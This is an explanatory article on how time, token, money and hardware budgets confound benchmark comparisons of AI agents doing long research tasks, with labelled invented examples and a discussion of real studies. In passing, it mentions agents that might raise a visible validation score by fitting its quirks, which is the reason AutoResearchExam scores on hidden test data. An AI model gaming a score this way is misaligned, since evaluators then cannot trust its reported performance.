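# Time limits and compute budgets as confounds in evaluating AI systems on long scientific tasks

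## How a budget enters a benchmark score

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the results. Developers, buyers and governments use benchmark scores to judge what an artificial intelligence (AI) system can do and to compare systems. Early language-model benchmarks consisted of questions that a system answered in one go, but many current ones use tasks that take hours, such as speeding up a program, training a small model or designing an aircraft. Somebody has to decide how long the system may work and how much it may spend, and the score depends on that decision as well as on the system's ability.

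Time limits and compute budgets (caps on computing work) can mislead anyone who compares scores. A confound is a factor that differs between two groups and could by itself produce the gap between them. If one system had a day and the other had an hour, the extra 23 hours are a confound. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) compares running a system on a tight budget to testing a human expert under severe time pressure, because a failure may mean only that the budget ran out.

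### Agents, runs and long tasks

The systems in question are agents, which are language models that work through a task in many steps, using tools such as a terminal. The harness is the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and instructions. As the AI developer Anthropic points out in *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, evaluating an agent means evaluating the harness and the model together. A run, which many papers call a "trial", is one attempt by an agent at one task. Results vary from run to run, so evaluators usually average the results of several runs.

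Models read and write text in tokens, units about the size of a short word or a piece of a longer one. Long runs use many tokens. On the 26 engineering tasks in *OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026), the best-scoring model averaged 211 million per task.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) lists turns, tool calls, tokens and clock time among the possible measures of a task's length, and warns that repeated failures can stretch a twenty-operation task to eighty. Research tasks are long mostly because of experiments. The benchmark *AutoLab* (2026) describes the work as a repeated cycle of inspecting something, changing it, running an experiment, measuring the outcome and refining. The agent gets useful evidence only after the experiment has run. Even then, according to *Toward Autonomous Long-Horizon Engineering for ML Research* (2026), a disappointing result may come from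 the interpretation, the code, the data processing or the infrastructure, and the agent may need another experiment to find out which. *AIM* (Choi, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues, 2026) accordingly identifies obtaining reliable evidence about ideas as the most resource-intensive part of automated research, while proposing them takes few resources.

Laboratory work adds physical delay. OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks connected the model GPT-5 to an automated laboratory to look for cheaper ways to make protein outside living cells. The system tested more than 36,000 reaction mixtures over six rounds, each building on the last, and *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer* reports a saving of 40% per gram of protein. The project took six months, according to the trade publication R&D World. A model that wrote twice as fast would presumably have saved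 little of that time. Most research on budgets comes from software, mathematics, security and machine learning, where experiments are programs that better hardware can speed up. Budgets also limit laboratory work, but a different budget may well run out first.

### Kinds of budget

A budget is any cap on what a run may use. The table lists the main kinds. Several examples come from *Setting Limits*, the manual page on caps in Inspect, the evaluation software of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI).

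| Budget | What it caps | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Elapsed real time (a wall-clock limit), or working time only | 4 to 18 hours per task in the benchmark of Cole and colleagues |
| Tokens | Text that the model reads and writes | 5 million to 100 million per run, depending on the benchmark, in the work of McFadyen and colleagues |
| Turns | Calls to the model | 300 in an illustration by AISI |
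| Money | Charges for the model | $2 per run in an illustration by AISI |
| Hardware | Processors and memory | One graphics processor on each of seven tasks of Cole and colleagues |
| Submissions | Answers that the agent may hand in | 999 per run in the work of McFadyen and colleagues |
| Labels | True answers or experimental measurements | Rationed bench tests of aircraft parts in a task of Cole and colleagues |
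| Preparation | Anything spent before the measured run that raises the score in it | A research brief that Choi and colleagues gave to every system that searches over ideas |

Even familiar units such as time and tokens need definitions. Inspect separates clock time from working time, which excludes time the agent spends waiting for an overloaded model service or for a person's approval. Its token limit can count all tokens, only the tokens the model writes, or a weighted mix, so a reported budget of half a million tokens is incomplete unless the evaluator specifies which tokens were counted.

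Several budgets often apply at once. Choi and colleagues allowed each run 300 experiments or 6 hours on system-optimization tasks, and 60 experiments or 24 hours on model-development tasks, whichever limit came first. The same rule therefore constrains systems differently, since a fast system runs out of experiments while a slow one runs out of time. *ScienceFlow* (2026) represents the budget as a vector, B = (B₁, …, B_K), with a separate limit for each resource.

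A run can also use less than its limit. In the two research projects in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), each agent had to balance its own token use, external compute and time. Both finished having spent less than half of the money budgeted for model calls.

Giving AI systems the same limit on one resource does not equalize their use of others. In *SpecPath* (2026), a study of coding agents, both harnesses had a limit of 1,200 seconds, but only one had a hard cost cap ($0.25). More generally, equal time limits do not ensure equal computation, because several agents working in parallel can use more computation than a single agent in the same time (*Stateless Language Agents*, 2026). A system can even use more tokens but cost less. In the results of Cole and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra used 89 million tokens per run at a cost of $235, while Anthropic's Claude Fable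 5.2 used 211 million at a cost of $105.

### The score curve

Let s(x) be the average score of a system when its budget is x. This function is the score curve, and a published benchmark result is normally one point on it. The system has reached a plateau when more budget adds almost nothing to its score. If several budgets apply, the curve for one holds only at the chosen values of the others. McFadyen and colleagues warn that an apparent plateau in tokens may reflect a cap on turns or a timeout.

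An evaluator can trace the curve by scoring the work at several points in one long run, or by starting separate runs with different limits. The two methods agree only if the limit does not affect how the agent works. The curve does not have to rise. On the aircraft task, Cole and colleagues saw some agents keep working after reaching their best design and submit a worse one.

The following numbers are invented. Suppose that two systems, A and B, attempt the same tasks under three wall-clock limits, with everything else equal.

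| Invented scores | 1 hour | 8 hours | 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.42 |
| System B | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| A minus B | +0.10 | 0.00 | −0.18 |

Someone who saw only the one-hour test would conclude that A is the better system. On the eight-hour test the two are about equal, and on the 24-hour test B is well ahead. Each comparison is correct for its own time limit, but none of them alone shows how the scores change with more time. Between the eight-hour and 24-hour tests, A gains just 0.02, which looks like a plateau, while B gains 0.20 and may keep improving.

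People who call a budget a "confound" may mean unequal budgets, crossing curves or censored runs, three problems that need different remedies.

### Unequal budgets

Now suppose that a developer tests A for 24 hours and compares it with a published one-hour score for B. The result is 0.42 against 0.20, and A appears more than twice as good. The gap of 0.22 splits into two parts:

s_A(24) − s_B(1) = [s_A(24) − s_B(24)] + [s_B(24) − s_B(1)] = −0.18 + 0.40

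The first bracket compares the systems at the same budget, where B scores higher. All of A's lead therefore comes from the 23 hours that B did not get. This is confounding in the strict sense, and giving both systems the same budget removes it. Comparing the systems at one hour instead splits the same gap into a lead of 0.10 for A and 0.12 from A's extra time. The share of the gap due to budget depends on the budget at which the systems are compared, because they gain differently from extra time.

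Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, documents the problem in nine published studies of multi-agent systems, in which several copies of a model exchange messages. Researchers often compare such a system with one model answering once, although the group makes many more model calls. The multi-agent system beat the single answer in 123 comparisons, but in 53 of them the advantage disappeared once the lone model could draw several answers and combine them. On one set of 14 pairings of model and benchmark, a single answer scored 0.670 on average, a debate among five agents 0.715, and a majority vote over five answers 0.747. Two rounds of debate among five agents use about ten model calls, far less compute than a day of experiments, but a difference in budget can confound the comparison in the same way at either scale.

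Because no comparison can match every resource exactly, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi has evaluators declare which ones they will match before they look at the outcomes. The audit then credits a gain only against a rival that had at least as much of those resources. If the curves never fall, a system that wins with the smaller budget would also win if both systems had the smaller budget, or both the larger. A's 24-hour win over B doesn't support that conclusion, because A had the larger budget.

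### Crossing curves

In the invented table, A beats B when both get one hour, but B beats A when both get 24. The curves cross at eight hours, so even with equal budgets, the ranking depends on which budget the evaluator chose. Both tests are fair, and a reader goes wrong only by applying the one-hour ranking to a day's work. The remedy is to measure at more budgets, since no single budget is the fair one. Crossings also occur in practice. Cole and colleagues found that the order of their models changes with the time limit.

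### Censored runs

A run is censored when its budget runs out before the agent succeeds. The term comes from survival analysis, the statistics of waiting times, where a study may end before the event has happened to everyone. *How Efficient Is Your Agent?* (Lotan, Feldman and Romano, 2026) applies it to agents. Let T be the number of interactions an agent needs to succeed and C the cap on interactions. If T is at most C, the evaluator observes T. Otherwise the evaluator learns only that T exceeds C, and can't tell whether the agent would have succeeded at the next interaction, later, or never.

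Inspect still scores a run that hits a limit, and AISI notes that the result is nearly always "incorrect". That score is a fair record of what the agent delivered within the budget C, but weak evidence of what the agent cannot do. Discarding such runs doesn't solve the problem. In Lotan and colleagues' work on predicting how many interactions a task will take, counting every censored run as a miss makes the predictions too cautious, while ignoring the misses that censoring hides makes them too optimistic.

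A count of censored runs can show that a ranking might change with more time. In the invented example, suppose the benchmark has 100 tasks, with one run on each, and the score is the share solved. After one hour, A has solved 30 tasks and given wrong answers on 55, and the time limit has stopped the other 15 runs. B has solved 20 and given wrong answers on 20, and the time limit has stopped 60. If more time would not change the results of the finished runs, A's score with unlimited time lies between 0.30 and 0.45, and B's between 0.20 and 0.80. A reader could therefore tell from the one-hour test alone that B might overtake A.

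The effect of censoring varies widely between benchmarks. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) examined Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of tasks that agents carry out in a computer terminal. More than half of all failed runs ended in a timeout, with shares from 18% to 68% depending on the harness. When the evaluators extended the time limits, up to 32 times the original, most of a 20-point gap between two harnesses running the same model closed, because the slower harness had mainly needed more time.

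By contrast, only 3.8% of runs reached the five-hour cap in *Agents' Last Exam* (2026). Those runs averaged 20.7 points out of 100, against 33.2 for the rest. Task difficulty explains part of the gap, since hard tasks tend to take longer and score lower. Within each of the benchmark's three difficulty tiers, the gap narrows to between 6 and 9 points. Even if the capped runs had scored as well as the others, the overall average would have risen by only about half a point.

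*Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) treats a run that ends without a solution as censored only if it hit a cap that the evaluator fixed in advance, independently of the agent's progress. It excludes runs that failed because software could not parse the agent's output. A run that the agent chooses to end is a separate case. One of the agents in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own automated reviewer had rejected the paper again, and it is not clear that more time would have helped.

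### Time-constrained and unconstrained setups

In a time-constrained setup, the evaluator stops the run at a time limit short enough that it could affect the result. The score therefore measures what the system delivers by the deadline. *TML-Bench* (2026), a data-science benchmark, uses limits of 240, 600 and 1,200 seconds because it treats producing a fast baseline and improving it step by step as different capabilities. The limit covers reading the task, training and revising, but not the final scoring.

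An unconstrained setup has no limit, or one that the evaluator sets high so that it will not bind. It is used to find out what the system can achieve at all with its harness and tools. *AgentTime* (2026), a study of how well agents estimate their own working time, removed the time caps and budgets from the benchmarks it borrowed so that they would not determine how long agents worked. According to McFadyen and colleagues, scores at high budgets indicate what well-resourced actors could achieve, and scores at low budgets indicate what people with few resources could achieve, including those who would misuse a model.

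Because every run costs money, "unconstrained" usually means a high cap, and whether the cap is high enough has to be tested. Few censored runs suggest that it is, but don't prove it. In Cole and colleagues' main experiment, 91% of runs ended with the agent's own final submission, yet all six models tested at several limits scored higher with more time, partly because some agents pace themselves according to the limit. In the invented example, 24 hours is close to an unconstrained test of A, but a longer run would be needed to tell whether the same is true of B. Buchanan and colleagues had stronger evidence at 32 times the original limit, where few timeouts remained except among the smallest models and the curves had flattened for most systems. Most of the remaining failures were on tasks that the agents, as configured, did not solve even with time left.

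## Wall-clock limits

Most benchmarks for research agents cap elapsed time, and the caps range from a few minutes to a full day. *TML-Bench* gives an agent 4, 10 or 20 minutes to build a model that makes predictions from a table of data. *1GC-7RC* (Kampa, Deuser and colleagues, 2026) allows 40 to 120 minutes for training small models in several areas of machine learning. *AutoLab* allows 2 hours for its smallest puzzles and 12 hours for developing a language model. *Auto-MD-bench* (Zhou, Zou and colleagues, 2026) gives agents 12 hours to build models that predict medical outcomes. *ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) takes recent conference papers, removes the method each paper proposed, and gives agents 12 or 24 hours to find their own.

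| Benchmark | Work | Time limit per run |
|---|---|---|
| *TML-Bench* | Four data-science competitions | 4, 10 or 20 minutes |
| 1GC-7RC, by Kampa and colleagues | Training small models, seven tasks | 40 to 120 minutes |
| *AutoLab* | Faster programs, puzzles and model training, 36 tasks | 2 to 12 hours |
| Auto-MD-bench, by Zhou and colleagues | Medical prediction, 15 tasks | 12 hours |
| ResearchGym, by Garikaparthi and colleagues | Improving on existing methods, five tasks | 12 hours, or 24 hours for the commercial agents Claude Code and Codex |

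A short limit can be part of what a benchmark measures. Kampa and colleagues want agents to weigh trying new ideas against training a promising model for longer, and a tight limit forces that choice. They allow more time for larger datasets, but the limit still affected the rules. Agents must train their models from scratch on six of the seven tasks. On the seventh, labelling every pixel of a photograph, they may start from pretrained weights because 80 minutes is too short to train a competitive model from scratch.

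Cost matters more for the longer limits. *AutoLab* balances realistic working conditions against the expense of running 36 tasks many times. Some of its training tasks use smaller models and shorter training than real projects would, so that an agent can finish several rounds of experiments. The evaluation still took 2,544 hours of running time. Garikaparthi and colleagues used a single GPU and time limits similar to those of other benchmarks, so that groups without a large computing cluster can repeat the work. Limits chosen for any of these reasons may end a run before scores have reached a plateau.

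Garikaparthi and colleagues checked whether more time would have helped. Their main agent, built on OpenAI's GPT-5, made most of its gains early and typically levelled off after about nine hours. They resumed the best run on each of the five tasks with 12 more hours and another $10 for model calls. The results did not improve, and the agent spent much of the extra time on retries. But they extended only the best runs, and runs that had gone badly might have had more to gain. The finding also may not hold for newer models.

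The commercial agents in the same study had twice the time and money from the start. Codex averaged 62% of the published results, and the researchers' own agent averaged 39%. The two differed in budget as well as model, although the failed extension suggests that time was not the main reason for the gap.

### More time to test a draft

*AutoDataBench* (Luo, Wang et al., 2026) reran one agent with four times as long to test whether low scores under a short limit were due to a lack of time.

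The benchmark measures whether an agent can write training material for another model. The agent receives an existing task and records of six attempts at it by the "target model", the model to be improved, which is always DeepSeek V4 Pro. The agent must write one new task of the same kind, with instructions, a working software environment and a program that checks the answer. In one example, the original task was to find an urgent customer email and post a summary of it, which the target model managed in all six attempts. As the agent, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 replaced it with a harder task that required reading a night's worth of alert emails and working out which critical incidents were still open. The target model solved that task in two of six attempts.

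Luo and colleagues used 24 original tasks, eight from each of three collections. Terminal-Bench covers software and terminal work, Terminal-Bench-Science covers scientific computing, and AutomationBench covers office workflows. The score for a new task is a product of three terms:

score = gate × difficulty × quality

The gate is 0 if the new task has any of eight defects, such as a checker that accepts wrong answers or a text that only changes the names in the original. Otherwise it is 1. Difficulty is 1 if the target model solves the new task in one to four of six attempts and 0 otherwise, because a model learns little from a task that it always or never solves. Quality ranges from 0 to 1, depending on how many of the target model's typical mistakes and hard decisions the new task brings out again. A separate model lists these beforehand, and the agent never sees the list. A new task that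 brings out three of five gets a quality score of 1.

Luo and colleagues tested five agents with 45 minutes per session. Kimi K3 scored highest, at 0.184. Between 75% and 85% of the new tasks were too easy or too hard. Luo and colleagues then reran Kimi K3 on the same 24 originals with 180 minutes per session.

| Kimi K3's score | 45 minutes | 180 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| AutomationBench | 0.31 | 0.56 |
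| Terminal-Bench-Science | 0.18 | 0.62 |
| Terminal-Bench | 0.06 | 0.44 |
| All 24 tasks | 0.184 | 0.541 |

Someone with only the 45-minute results would conclude that, of the three collections, Kimi K3 is best at writing office tasks, but it did best on scientific computing with 180 minutes. Each collection has eight tasks, so the individual figures are rough, but all three rose by a wide margin with the longer limit.

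Nearly all of the gain from 0.184 to 0.541 must have come from the difficulty term. At 45 minutes, 21% of Kimi K3's new tasks fell in the right range of difficulty. Of those, 90% passed the gate, and the ones that passed had an average quality of 0.967. Perfect results on the gate and on quality would have raised the score only to about 0.21. To reach 0.541, the agent had to get more than half of its tasks into the right range.

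More time helps agents get the difficulty right because an agent cannot predict by reasoning alone how often the target model will solve a draft. It has to test the draft on the model, revise it and test again. Luo and colleagues read through the sessions and found that agents spent most of their time on the records of earlier attempts and left the difficulty tests to the last few minutes. Agents also judged a draft by a single test attempt, or edited it after the test and submitted the new version untested.

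Whether an agent can complete this cycle depends on how long one attempt by the target model takes compared with the agent's time limit. One of the original science tasks, a calculation about a quantum magnet, has a five-hour limit. An agent with 45 minutes could not observe even one full-length attempt at a new task that slow. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, avoided this problem by writing an optics task with a 20-minute limit, which the target model solved in three of six attempts. The problem is worse in laboratory research. The automated search for cheaper protein production described earlier took six months to complete six rounds of experiments, so any limit in the first table would have expired before the system had results from the first round.

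The experiment changed reasoning effort along with the time limit. Kimi K3 ran at its default effort in the 45-minute sessions and at its maximum, which makes a model think longer, in the 180-minute sessions. Luo and colleagues therefore claim only that the score rises with the longer limit, and do not say how much of the rise comes from time. They gave the longer limit to only one agent, so the experiment also cannot show whether the ranking of the five would change.

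The long sessions were hardly more efficient than the short ones.

| Kimi K3 | 45-minute limit | 180-minute limit |
|---|---|---|
| Average length of a session | 45.7 minutes | 139 minutes |
| Average cost of a session | $2.23 | $7.62 |
| Usable tasks from 48 sessions (worked out from the costs) | about 9 | about 29 |
| Time per usable task | 244 minutes | 230 minutes |
| Cost per usable task | $11.88 | $12.62 |

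A company that needs thousands of training tasks would gain almost nothing by switching to long sessions, even though the benchmark score nearly triples, because the score measures output per session, not per hour. A longer session helps when someone needs a usable replacement for one particular task and has only one try. The dollar figures leave out the agent's trial runs of the target model. Long sessions probably contain more of these runs, so the full cost per task probably rose by more than the table shows. Judging by the average session lengths, the shorter limit must have cut off nearly all sessions, whereas many of the longer ones ended before the limit.

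### Four, ten and twenty minutes

Extra minutes may make little difference on easier tasks. *TML-Bench* compares ten open-weight models on four data-science competitions under three time limits. For each combination of model, competition and limit, it reports the median result of five successful runs.

Average performance rose with the time limit, but unevenly. In 23 of the 40 combinations of model and competition, the result never got worse as the limit increased from 4 to 10 to 20 minutes. If time made no difference and the order of the three results were random, about 7 would show that pattern. More time clearly helped, but five runs are too few to give a reliable curve for any single model.

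The gains among the best models were small. In a competition to forecast the number of people walking through a city centre, MiniMax M2.1 had the lowest error at all three limits, and raising the limit from 4 to 20 minutes reduced that error by 2%. In predicting which customers would leave a bank, MiniMax M2.1 led at 4 minutes with a score of 0.9267, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. OpenAI's GPT OSS 120B led at 20 minutes with 0.9280. These two scores are so close that the change of leader may be noise.

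Three features of the design make it hard to isolate the effect of time. The instructions change along with the limit, and at 20 minutes they steer the agent towards XGBoost, a standard method for tabular data, so some of the improvement may come from better advice. The medians cover only successful runs. A run that exceeds its limit counts as a timeout even if it has produced a finished file, so a limit that is too short for a model lowers that model's success rate without changing its median.

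The third problem is the common scale on which *TML-Bench* averages the competitions. At each limit, the best model in a competition gets 1 and the worst gets 0, so a model's scaled score can rise because another model did badly. In the bank competition, one model scored 0.813 at 20 minutes. If that was the lowest result, a model with 0.920 would get 0.93 on the common scale. If the lowest result had been 0.910, the same model would have got 0.56. The count of 23 in 40 does not have this problem, because it uses the original scores.

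### A lead that depends on the window

Bespoke Labs' *AutoResearchExam* has 29 machine-learning research tasks, and every model works in the same harness for 24 hours. An agent may submit solutions as often as it likes. After each submission, it learns how much time remains and its score on a validation set (data reserved for checking progress). Bespoke Labs also scores the best submission so far on hidden test data and never shows the agent the result. This guards against agents that improve the visible score by fitting the quirks of the validation set.

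Tasks have different measures, such as accuracy or speed, so Bespoke Labs converts each one into a reward between 0 and 1. A trivial solution gets about 0, and a strong reference solution typically gets 0.5. The main result is the average hidden-test reward over the whole run, weighted by time:

AUARC = (r₁Δt₁ + r₂Δt₂ + … + rₙΔtₙ) / T

AUARC ("area under the AutoResearch curve") is the agent's average reward over the total time T, with the reward rᵢ that the agent holds during interval i weighted by the interval's length Δtᵢ. An improvement in the second hour adds more to the average than the same improvement in the twentieth, because the agent holds it for longer.

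A small invented example shows how this works. Agent P reaches a reward of 0.5 after one hour and never improves on it. Agent Q reaches 0.3 after one hour and 0.6 after eight hours. Both hold a reward of 0 during the first hour. Over 24 hours, their averages are:

P: (0 × 1 + 0.5 × 23) / 24 = 0.479

Q: (0 × 1 + 0.3 × 7 + 0.6 × 16) / 24 = 0.488

Over 12 hours, P would have averaged 0.458 and Q 0.375. Q has the better solution from hour 8 onwards, but its average does not catch up until hour 22, because it needs 14 hours with a lead of 0.1 to make up for the seven hours it spent 0.2 behind.

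The real results follow a similar pattern. GPT-6 Astra often starts with a strong solution and has the higher average reward for about the first three hours. After that, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 has better solutions on average. But it takes the lead on the time-averaged score only by hour 22, and that lead is narrow. A two-hour benchmark would favour Astra on either measure. At 12 hours, the winner would depend on whether the evaluator scored the latest solution or the average over time. At 24 hours, Fable 5.1 is ahead on both, but with only 29 tasks, a narrow lead might not hold if the experiment were repeated.

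These readings all come from 24-hour runs in which the agents knew how much time was left. An agent with a three-hour deadline might work differently, so the early part of the curve is only an estimate of the results a short benchmark would give.

Even a day was too short for scores to settle. About 79% of the runs by Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 still improved after the twelfth hour, as did about 76% of those by Qwen3.8 Max and Grok 4.6. GPT-5, by contrast, plateaued at nine hours in the work of Garikaparthi and colleagues. The tasks, models and harnesses all differ, so no single factor explains the contrast, but it does suggest that when scores level off depends on the agent and the tasks. An evaluator who finds a plateau cannot assume that the next model will reach one at the same hour. Bespoke Labs also found only a weak relation between a model's number of submissions and its score, and the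 models that submitted more tended to score slightly lower. A one-sentence hint taken from earlier runs, however, can replace part of a long run.

### Equal time and unequal work

Two agents with the same wall-clock limit can get through very different amounts of work. Research agents mostly work in rounds, each with a decision and an experiment. Roughly,

number of rounds = T / (time for the model + time for the experiment + waiting time)

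where T is the limit. The time for the model depends on how much it writes and on the serving speed, which is the number of tokens per second that the company running the model delivers. Suppose that a model writes 12,000 tokens per round and nothing has to wait. At 100 tokens per second this takes two minutes, and at 50 tokens per second it takes four. The numbers in the table are invented.

| Length of one experiment | Limit | Full rounds at 100 tokens per second | Full rounds at 50 tokens per second |
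|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 2 hours | 40 | 24 |
| 5 minutes | 2 hours | 17 | 13 |
| 1 hour | 12 hours | 11 | 11 |

Serving speed makes a large difference when experiments are short and almost none when they take an hour. Most of the evidence on time limits comes from software tasks with short experiments. In a laboratory, where one measurement can take a day, waiting for an instrument would probably matter far more than the speed of the model.

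Evaluators often do not control serving speed. *AutoLab* accessed Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 through Microsoft's Azure, Kimi K2.6 through Cloudflare, and DeepSeek V4 Pro through a reseller called TokenRouter. If one service was slower than another, the models on it had less time for experiments under the same limit. A limit on working time only partly corrects for this, because a slow service uses up working time even when it is not overloaded.

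A model can also use up the time limit by reasoning at length before it acts. On a puzzle about making a program run faster on a simulated processor, Kimi K2.6 ran out of time in all three runs after 2 to 11 steps and scored 0. DeepSeek V4 Pro took fewer than ten actions in 9 of its 12 runs on GPU programming tasks. It averaged 0.00 on those tasks, while the smaller DeepSeek V4 Flash averaged 0.24, although the two models scored almost the same across the whole benchmark. *AutoLab* attributes the timeouts to very long chains of reasoning. Because the time limit cut these runs off, the zeros are poor evidence about what the larger model could do if given a day.

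On a two-hour task to speed up one of the basic calculations in a language model, Claude Opus 4.6 went through 44 rounds of testing and revision in about 40 minutes. It cut the program's running time from 750 milliseconds to 18, compared with 100 for the reference solution.

Agents may also leave much of their time unused. In the study by Kampa and colleagues, Codex with GPT-5.5 stopped after about half of its allotted time on average, while the other six agents typically used all of theirs. It still had the best average result on three of the seven tasks. On some tasks it trained two to four small models at once on the single graphics processor, combined them, and ended the session when the combination scored well. Training models in parallel lets an agent try more in an hour, but the jobs share the processor and memory, so each may run more slowly than it would alone.

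An agent can also use up time without making progress. Garikaparthi and colleagues describe one that sent more than 55 messages over at least ten minutes to check on a training job without noticing it had stalled. Another agent started three jobs in parallel, saw empty log files, assumed the jobs had failed and cancelled all three after 52 minutes.

Zhou and colleagues provide the cleanest comparison, because they held almost everything except the harness constant. Four systems used the same model, Qwen3.8 Flash, on virtual machines with eight processor threads and 16 gigabytes of memory, with a limit of 12 hours per run. One of them, AIDE, normally stops after a set number of steps, so Zhou and colleagues raised that number to 100,000 to make it stop at the time limit instead. In the table, a score of 0 means the predictions carry no information and 1 means they are perfect.

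| System | Tokens read per run | Tokens written per run | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIDE | 0.65 million | 0.28 million | 0.474 |
| AI Scientist v2 | 4.29 million | 1.69 million | 0.355 |
| Codex | 26.88 million | 0.17 million | 0.517 |
| Autoresearch | 51.44 million | 0.30 million | 0.518 |

Autoresearch read 79 times as many tokens as AIDE in the same 12 hours, probably in large part because coding agents reread their growing history at every step. But token counts do not measure useful work. Autoresearch is Codex with added instructions to make one change at a time and keep only the changes that help. It read almost twice as many tokens as plain Codex and got the same score. AI Scientist v2 wrote the most tokens and scored lowest, mainly because 12 of its 45 runs ended with a file in the wrong format. Without those runs, its average score was 0.467.

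Agents given the same time limit can also differ widely in cost. In the 45-minute sessions of Luo and colleagues, the five agents' average times were between 41 and 48 minutes, but their average costs were between $0.50 and $5.77.

### Processors and memory

Hardware affects how many experiments fit into an hour. When the task is to make a program faster, it can also affect the score directly. *AutoLab* scores such tasks by comparing the running time m of the agent's program with that of the starting program, m_B, and that of a reference solution, m_R:

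score = ½ × log(m_B / m) / log(m_B / m_R)

The score cannot go below 0 or above 1. In the task on which Claude Opus 4.6 did so well, m_B is 0.75 seconds and m_R is 0.10 seconds. A program that also takes 0.10 seconds scores 0.50. If the evaluator used a machine twice as fast without measuring m_B and m_R again, the same program would take 0.05 seconds and score 0.67, and even the unchanged starting program would score 0.17. *AutoLab* therefore measured both values on the machines it used for the evaluation, and they do not apply to other hardware.

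Memory is easier to overlook. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* describes an experiment that began when the company ran Terminal-Bench 2.0 on rented machines and its scores did not match those on the public leaderboard. Up to 6% of the tasks were failing because of infrastructure errors, most of which had nothing to do with the model's ability.

The cause was how the system enforced memory and processor limits. Each task runs in a container, an isolated environment with its own share of the machine. Terminal-Bench recommends an amount of memory and processing power for each task. Anthropic had treated this amount as both a guarantee and a ceiling, so the system immediately shut down any container that exceeded it, even briefly. The provider used for the public leaderboard allows containers to exceed it for short periods.

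Anthropic then ran the benchmark at six settings, from strict enforcement of the recommended amounts to no cap. The Claude model, harness and tasks stayed the same.

| Setting | Runs lost to infrastructure errors | Success rate compared with strict enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Strict enforcement (1×) | 5.8% | – |
| Three times the recommended amounts (3×) | 2.1% | No clear difference |
| No cap | 0.5% | 6 points higher |

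The main effect of extra resources, up to three times the recommended amounts, was to prevent crashes. The error rate fell by 3.7 points, but any change in the success rate was small enough to be explained by chance. Most of the runs that had crashed were not on track to reach a correct answer anyway.

Beyond that point, the extra resources made the tasks easier. Between the 3× setting and no cap, errors fell by another 1.6 points while the success rate rose by almost 4. Even if every run saved from a crash had succeeded, those runs would account for less than half of the gain. The rest came from approaches that work only with plenty of memory, such as installing large software packages or running demanding tests.

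One task asks the agent to fit a Bayesian network, a type of statistical model. Some AI models begin by installing the usual data-science packages. If memory is limited, the container fails during installation, before the agent has written any of its solution. Other models write the mathematics themselves using the programming language's basic tools, which takes far less memory. A tight memory cap therefore favours models that use little memory, while a generous one favours models that make good use of heavy tools. In principle this could reverse a ranking, as a change of time limit could. Anthropic found an effect in the same direction in several Claude models but did not rigorously test other companies' models.

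The effect is smaller where tasks need less memory. On SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software bugs, Anthropic varied the memory on 227 problems with ten runs each. Five times the standard amount raised the score by 1.54 points. Research tasks that train models or process large datasets are probably closer to Terminal-Bench in their sensitivity to memory, or even more sensitive.

Anthropic recommends that benchmarks specify a guaranteed amount of resources and a higher ceiling for each task, set so that scores at the two levels differ by no more than noise. For Terminal-Bench 2.0, a ceiling of three times the guaranteed amount meets that criterion. Until evaluators publish and match such settings, Anthropic advises scepticism about any leaderboard lead of less than 3 points, and many of the leads at the top of coding leaderboards are no larger than that.

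Anthropic's engineers also noticed that success rates vary with the time of day, probably because the model service responds more slowly when many people use it. They have not measured this effect formally. A developer can avoid it by reserving hardware for its own tests, but outside evaluators cannot easily do this. They may therefore get a lower score for the same model with the same tasks and time limit. Anthropic suggests repeating public coding evaluations at different hours and on different days to average out the variation.

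## Token and money budgets

A slow model service reduces the amount of text an agent can read and write under a time limit, but not under a token cap. A money cap can also cover the cost of experiments, which a token cap leaves out. The agent's score still depends on how high the evaluator sets either cap.

McFadyen and colleagues measured that dependence for tokens. They ran six models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five benchmarks. The models were Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4. Each model attempted each task ten times in the same simple harness, five times with feedback on whether each submitted answer was right and five times without. The researchers also included earlier AISI results on two security benchmarks, with ten models on one, five on the other and five runs per task.

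| Benchmark | Work | Tasks | Token cap per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Tasks in a computer terminal | 86 | 10 million |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Changes to real software projects | 100 | 30 million |
| FrontierMath | Expert-level mathematics | 12 | 10 million |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert questions from many academic fields | 100 | 5 million |
| HealthBench (hard questions) | Medical conversations, marked against physicians' criteria | 100 | 10 million |
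| Capture-the-flag suite | Breaking into small test systems to find a hidden code | 71 | 50 million |
| The Last Ones | A simulated 32-step attack on a company network | 1 | 100 million |

The caps on the first five benchmarks are 10 to 1,000 times typical defaults, although some published tests of SWE-Bench Pro already allow about half of the 30 million tokens. The count includes everything the model reads and writes, including its reasoning. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so when a run's history passed 130,000 tokens, the model replaced the earlier part with a summary it wrote and continued.

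### From runs to a score curve

McFadyen and colleagues did not repeat the runs at every budget. They let each run continue up to the cap and recorded when it succeeded. Let sᵢ be the best score that run i achieves, and κᵢ the number of tokens it has used when it first achieves that score. At a budget of t tokens, the run contributes

Sᵢ(t) = sᵢ if κᵢ ≤ t, and 0 otherwise

and the score curve is the average of Sᵢ(t) over all runs. On most of the benchmarks, sᵢ is 1 if any submitted answer is correct and 0 if none is. Suppose that three of four runs first give a correct answer after 0.4, 2 and 6 million tokens, and the fourth never does. The curve then stands at 0.25 for a budget of 1 million tokens, 0.50 for 5 million and 0.75 for 10 million.

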